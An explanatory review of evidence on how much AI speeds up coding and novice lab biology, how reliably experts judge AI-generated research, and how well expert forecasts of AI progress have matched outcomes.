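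Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves 80% of the time on 30 of them and none on the other 70. The true saving is 24%, but if she holds back the 30 tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but it cannot say by how much.

This leaves researchers relying again on the kind of estimate that the original trial called into question. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The two measures differ because people use AI for jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand. For example, a dashboard that AI builds in minutes may save hours of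 work but add little to a project.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may well overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

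To avoid relying on workers' own estimates, METR used an LLM judge to estimate how long tasks from 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real speedup. Like workers' estimates, the judge's were made without data on how long those same tasks took anyone without AI.

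Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, he infers that AI coding tools more than double an Anthropic researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Experts do not always overestimate AI's effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi describes a later investigation of Anthropic by METR, which concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Subtracting 40 points from every expert estimate based on the 2025 trial would therefore be a poor correction.

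### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Estimates of uplift matter even more in biology, where AI developers have to judge whether a system could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this kind of help, run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

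The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Laboratory measurements determined success, so expert opinion played little part in the scoring. The staff who made the measurements did not know which group a sample came from.

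Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the interval around that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

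AI may have helped more with individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data are also compatible with a slightly lower success rate or one more than twice as high.

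Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The AI group could see whether their cells were alive, and this may have corrected their expectations; METR's developers had no comparable check. Both groups of novices named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What experts had expected

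In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' trial before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks, and the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

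| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Chance could explain why the internet group did worse than the overall median of 12%, but it probably doesn't explain the AI group's result. Even if the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, a group of 77 people would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

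The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which Parry and colleagues suggest may mean that skill at forecasting helps more than knowledge of the field. But the virologists' largest mistake was overestimating novices without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the observed ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0, though individual virologists may have expected quite different ratios. The differences between the groups are also uncertain because the groups were small.

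Because of these overestimates, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that many more people would succeed than did. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but these too had made the tasks look easier than they were.

Forecasters who had mainly seen AI systems do well on written tests had some reason to expect a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. In the laboratory, novices had to keep cells alive and carry out the advice by hand, and they often lacked the knowledge to notice when it was wrong.

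### Applying the result to later models

The trial tested models available between June and August 2025. Its upper limit of 2.62 on the benefit for a typical task does not apply to newer models, which may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR. Participants received two of them late, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

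The trial's results depend on the participants as well as the models. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to it. More practised users might get better help from the same models, but those who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone does not seem to be enough. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

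In other respects, working in the laboratory was easier than working outside it would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so completing all three would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus alone. They advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The senior author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster written tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he expects later ones to be quicker to set up.

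After learning the result, the forecasters revised their predictions. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. This range is surprisingly narrow because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, even for the 2025 models. The forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the result, so their new agreement is weak evidence that they are right about newer models.

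## Open-ended research: judging ideas, papers and discoveries

In the laboratory trial, a novice's cells were either alive or dead, so everyone could see whether the forecasts had been right. Research can rarely be judged by a single result like that. Readers of a paper want to know whether its findings are correct, new and important, and whose work they are. A finding can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, so a correct finding may still be old or trivial.

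An expert may judge some aspects of a research paper reliably and others poorly. Suppose an AI system writes a paper about a way to make language models invent fewer facts. A specialist can check the experiments by reading and rerunning the code. To know whether the method is new, she must have read the relevant earlier papers, and missing one can make her wrong. To judge its importance, she has to predict what other researchers will do with it over several years. To tell whether the system came up with the method on its own, she needs to know what was in its training data and instructions, which she usually can't see.

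### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford compared human and AI research ideas in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The human ideas came from 49 researchers. The AI system, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes. A group of 79 researchers reviewed the human and AI ideas without knowing which were which, and rated the AI ideas as more novel.

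The team then tested these ratings by having researchers carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose a topic, and the team randomly assigned them an idea within it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

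| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human lead look firmer on most measures, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about ideas. The study therefore establishes that reviewers of the proposals had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

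Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The people who carried out AI ideas worked somewhat fewer hours than those who carried out human ideas (94 against 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for following the original idea. Si and colleagues point out that reviewers of a proposal have to guess the experimental results that reviewers of a paper can read. But this is also true of human ideas, whose effectiveness scores hardly changed.

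The way the agent chose its ideas may explain part of the difference. It picked the few that looked good on paper from thousands, whereas the human authors had no such pool. If how good an idea looks on paper is only loosely related to its quality, the chosen ideas will tend to look better than they are. Reviewers who learned to judge ideas from human proposals would have little reason to correct for this.

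The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an experiment cannot change whether someone has published an idea before. The full papers may have made the overlap with earlier work more obvious, or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of the whole project, including its novelty. In the second case, a "novelty" score partly measures how much the reviewer liked the work.

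The steady average scores for human ideas also overstate how well reviewers judged individual ideas. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so reviewers could be right about human ideas on average and still be poor at picking the ones that would work. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after execution was moderately negative.

These ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned projects that one person could finish in three months, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current systems. The difficulty of judging a proposal is more likely to have persisted. Using an LLM to judge proposals could make this harder, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts do.

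### How often two committees accept the same papers

Reviewers of a finished paper can see its results, but they still disagree a good deal. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions through two separate committees, each with at least three reviewers per paper (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 10% of submissions (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

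The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed if the conference had run the process again, according to a summary by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. These two figures fit together. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25. If both accept x papers, then

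2(25 − x) = 25, so x = 12.5.

Each committee therefore rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees picking 25 papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, so the observed 75% corresponds to a kappa of 0.33, close to that of physicians applying the HealthBench criteria.

The 2014 organisers also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but had some among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations measure importance only roughly, but this suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones will matter.

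Acceptance is also limited evidence that a paper is correct. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

The acceptance of an AI-written paper is hard to interpret. Sakana, an AI company, entered three manuscripts by its AI Scientist in a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference on language processing had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, with human help on the manuscript and the reply to reviewers. Both results show that reviewers may judge such a paper good enough, but they don't give a success rate for either system, because a developer can easily submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the company reported the number of attempts.

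### Authors grade attempts at their own question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question better than a conference reviewer does. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not made public, gave each question to an AI agent, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples.

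The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. People repaired a fault in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did not help with the research question.

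Both authors rejected the papers. On a six-point scale, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the tabular paper a 1. They thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ones. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the tabular project, the agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Nguyen called this inference "a huge leap".

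An author who has spent months on a question can quickly see whether an attempt makes progress, and the agents could not look up the findings because they were unpublished. But she knows that an AI system wrote the paper, and she may favour her own approach. A referee can accept a proof that takes an unfamiliar route once she has checked the steps, but for an experiment she has to decide whether an unfamiliar dataset or measure was a sensible choice, which leaves more room for preference.

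Africa and Nguyen are also co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate itself. The paper discloses this. Africa and Nguyen's main objections are specific enough for others to check. For example, anyone can see that both drafts exceeded the nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and other materials to allow such checks, though they withheld some while one of the original papers remained unpublished. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections, including hand-picked data.

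Those AI reviews don't show that an AI system can tell good research from bad. Most were "weak rejects", and the agents' own review step never accepted a draft, but a reviewer that rejects everything would look equally accurate on two bad papers. The human grades have a similar limitation, because the authors did not grade any other human attempt at the same question. Adding a draft by a capable researcher who had the same six days, and hiding who wrote each draft, would make the grades easier to interpret.

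Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a "weak accept". If that was right for each paper and the results were independent, both would fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time.

Unlike the two grades, the logs show when each agent gave up a hypothesis, on what evidence, and with how much of its budget left (more than half in both runs). Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. Sol improved on the earlier run by using real-world data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its whole budget in just over two days. The repeat makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused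 the failures, though it doesn't show how common they are on other questions.

Two cases can show that something is possible, and the successful engineering is the clearer result here. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered that question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reason the research failed is less clear. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or stuck to an early belief, and the logs seem compatible with all three explanations. Developers make similar judgement calls when they measure how much research their systems lead.

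### What a rejection leaves out

Attempts that differ greatly in quality can all receive a verdict of "reject". Before their main runs, Kirgis and colleagues tried the same model without extended reasoning and got papers too poor to send to the authors. The papers from the main runs also failed, but their writing and literature reviews were much better. Separate scores preserve some of this information. For example, the personas paper received 3 out of 4 for originality and 1 out of 4 for clarity.

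In the comparison of 12 models on one AI-safety experiment, some of the failed attempts were close to success. The models had to build a game in which two debaters reveal parts of an image to a judge, one arguing for the truth and the other for a lie. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote mostly correct code with small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. Under pass-or-fail grading, that code gets the same score as GPT-3's attempts, which soon strayed from the task.

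The grader could give partial credit because the experiment had been public since 2018, so it was possible to list what a correct version contained. Nobody can write such a list for an open question. Graders could still record steps that any good project needs, such as a fair test of the main hypothesis, but a brilliant project might skip some of them.

### Solved problems that had already been solved

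In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Mathematicians had already published the solutions it found. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. He said that the post badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted it.

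The mistake was about novelty, not mathematics. No search can prove that a result is new, because it may miss the one earlier paper that would prove it old. An expert who says she has never seen a result therefore provides evidence only about what she has read. Bloom's list was a specialist's careful record, and it still missed papers that a language model could find. Finding them was useful, since a forgotten solution is hard to search for when its author used different terms. AI systems have since proved results that were open, including the Navier-Stokes theorem, so the episode is a poor guide to what later systems can do. Faulty attribution has persisted, however, and First Proof's referees found plenty of it in 2026.

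### The enzyme dispute

The next dispute was about unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its agents had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a string of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. It was beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* explains that this arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

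Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). He said they had recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement. The group had not published any of this, but he said he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work.

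Mestre's account makes it more likely that the pattern is real. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe high levels of RNA from the repeats during infection. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data and identified the same RNA genes. If the two groups worked independently, their agreement is stronger evidence than an outside reviewer's approval of the report would be.

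Whether the find was new depends on whether unpublished knowledge counts. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. A 2021 paper had described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it in one giant virus, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic claimed a new finding, that the repeats, the enzyme and the second gene form one system, and said it knew of no published description of that system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about it. Both statements can be true. A literature search would not have found Mestre's work, but asking a few specialists in these enzymes before the announcement probably would have.

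Nobody can yet say how important the system is, because its function is unknown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results did not demonstrate gene editing, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. These opinions are compatible, since a pattern can deserve study and still turn out to have no use. Laboratory work will eventually provide the feedback all three experts now lack.

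Expertise in biology helps least with the question of credit. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. The scientists did give the agents five example enzymes, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Yoon and colleagues say session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats.

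An outside auditor with access to the full prompts, session records and training data could resolve much of this. Anthropic could also repeat the search with the same prompts and a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings. If that model also found the repeats, the discovery did not require his work, though this would not prove how the original agents made it. If it failed, the reason might only be that an older model is less capable.

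## Expert forecasts of AI progress scored against results

It may take years of laboratory work to show what Anthropic's enzyme system does and which expert judged it most accurately, but researchers can check a forecast of a benchmark score as soon as the forecast date arrives. They have compared several sets of such forecasts with the results. Experts mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, while several well-known predictions about AI at work were overestimates.

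### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the same squared gap that Tetlock and colleagues used for forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. For a stated probability p and an outcome o (1 or 0), it is

B = (p − o)².

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December. If it passes, her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, her score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

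Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. But it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. If the true chance is always 70%, someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by only 0.01 per question on average. Luck would hide that difference until they had answered more than 300 independent questions.

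*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, while members of the public scored about 0.121. Raw averages from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are much easier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, therefore adjusts for difficulty, as its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. The adjustment gives less credit for good forecasts on easy questions and smaller penalties for poor ones on hard questions.

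### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Benchmark forecasts are easy to score because somebody runs the test and publishes the result. Forecasts of AI's consequences usually concern later dates, and many are conditional. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, who on average gave a 14% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. If progress is rapid, they expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 59.3%. That forecast can't be checked if progress is slower. Even if progress is rapid and the share falls, economists will still have to work out how much of the fall AI caused.

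Skill at ordinary forecasting questions may not help enough with conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People may not have the same weakness, but a record on ordinary questions is at best indirect evidence of skill at the conditional questions that governments care about.

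Other forecasts will require a judgement even after their date has passed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 9 a 24% chance. Reasonable people may well disagree in 2040 about which level AI has reached.

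### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast well over a few years hold different views about long-run dangers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions, out of 172, to have known outcomes.

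Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
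| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). The first three rows are harder to interpret because people who spread their probability over several possible scores will give each one a fairly low probability. But the models did score significantly higher than both groups expected. The four failures are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four forecasts wrong.

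The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because experts tend to expect a lot of the technologies they study, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress in green technology, where this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

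Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

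The participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so neither people who worry about extinction nor sceptics can point to a better record. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of each person's accuracy score, which pulls any correlation towards zero. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom then affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

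An earlier set of contests suggests that feedback can improve forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both predicted too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

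### The current panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

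A reader's comment on that report makes the miss look slightly less severe. The set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast amounted to about two. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score on record, and panellists should have allowed for one of many models getting lucky on one of several problem sets.

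The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons also looks too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That was just short of both medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

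Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies that the record would double about every seven months. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, predicted six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. In his review of the forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. The same uncertainty plausibly explains much of the panel's error too.

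Todd was too cautious about FrontierMath. He predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between those dates, which probably accounts for some of the later rise, but the 2025 score had beaten his forecast before the corrections.

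Todd also reports that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic together would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters therefore underestimated AI use and revenue as well as benchmark results. Todd has long argued that advanced AI may arrive soon, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, but he includes his own mistakes and most of his figures are easy to check.

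The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof counts, his Brier score on that forecast is 0.86.

The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were somewhat bolder. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the 2026 proof settles that question, the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the proof had come in 2039. A forecast can therefore get a respectable score despite a large error in timing. Asking for probabilities at several dates would reveal such errors.

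### Forecasts that expected too much

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five and judged four wrong: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which participants in the forecasting tournament had thought very unlikely.

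This record is not comparable with the panel's, because the ledger covers the loudest predictions, and people who make those tend to hold extreme views. Scoring them also requires deciding what counts as "joining the workforce", which is much less clear than a test score. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He makes a similar assessment of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and events have so far moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. But its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

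Experts also expected too much of AI in the two controlled trials described earlier, one with experienced programmers and one with laboratory novices. The revenue figures don't fit well with the idea that experts underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it in practice, although customers may pay for a tool before it saves them much time. Most forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

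### Asking about tasks or about jobs

The date an expert gives can depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. One version of the question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asks the same about every occupation.

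The researchers consistently put the date when machines can do every job more than half a century after the date when they can do every task better than people. The two dates should be nearly the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can presumably do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the first three surveys. The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

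| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all jobs | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about jobs, respondents had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case just beforehand could well have led them to give a later date.

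Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Some researchers were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. Researchers' answers therefore implied 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on whether the question was about their own field, all tasks or all jobs.

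In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042, but their median date for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was 12 years later. The two forecasts are technically compatible, because a machine could beat human mathematicians without solving their hardest open problems, but probably few respondents had that distinction in mind.

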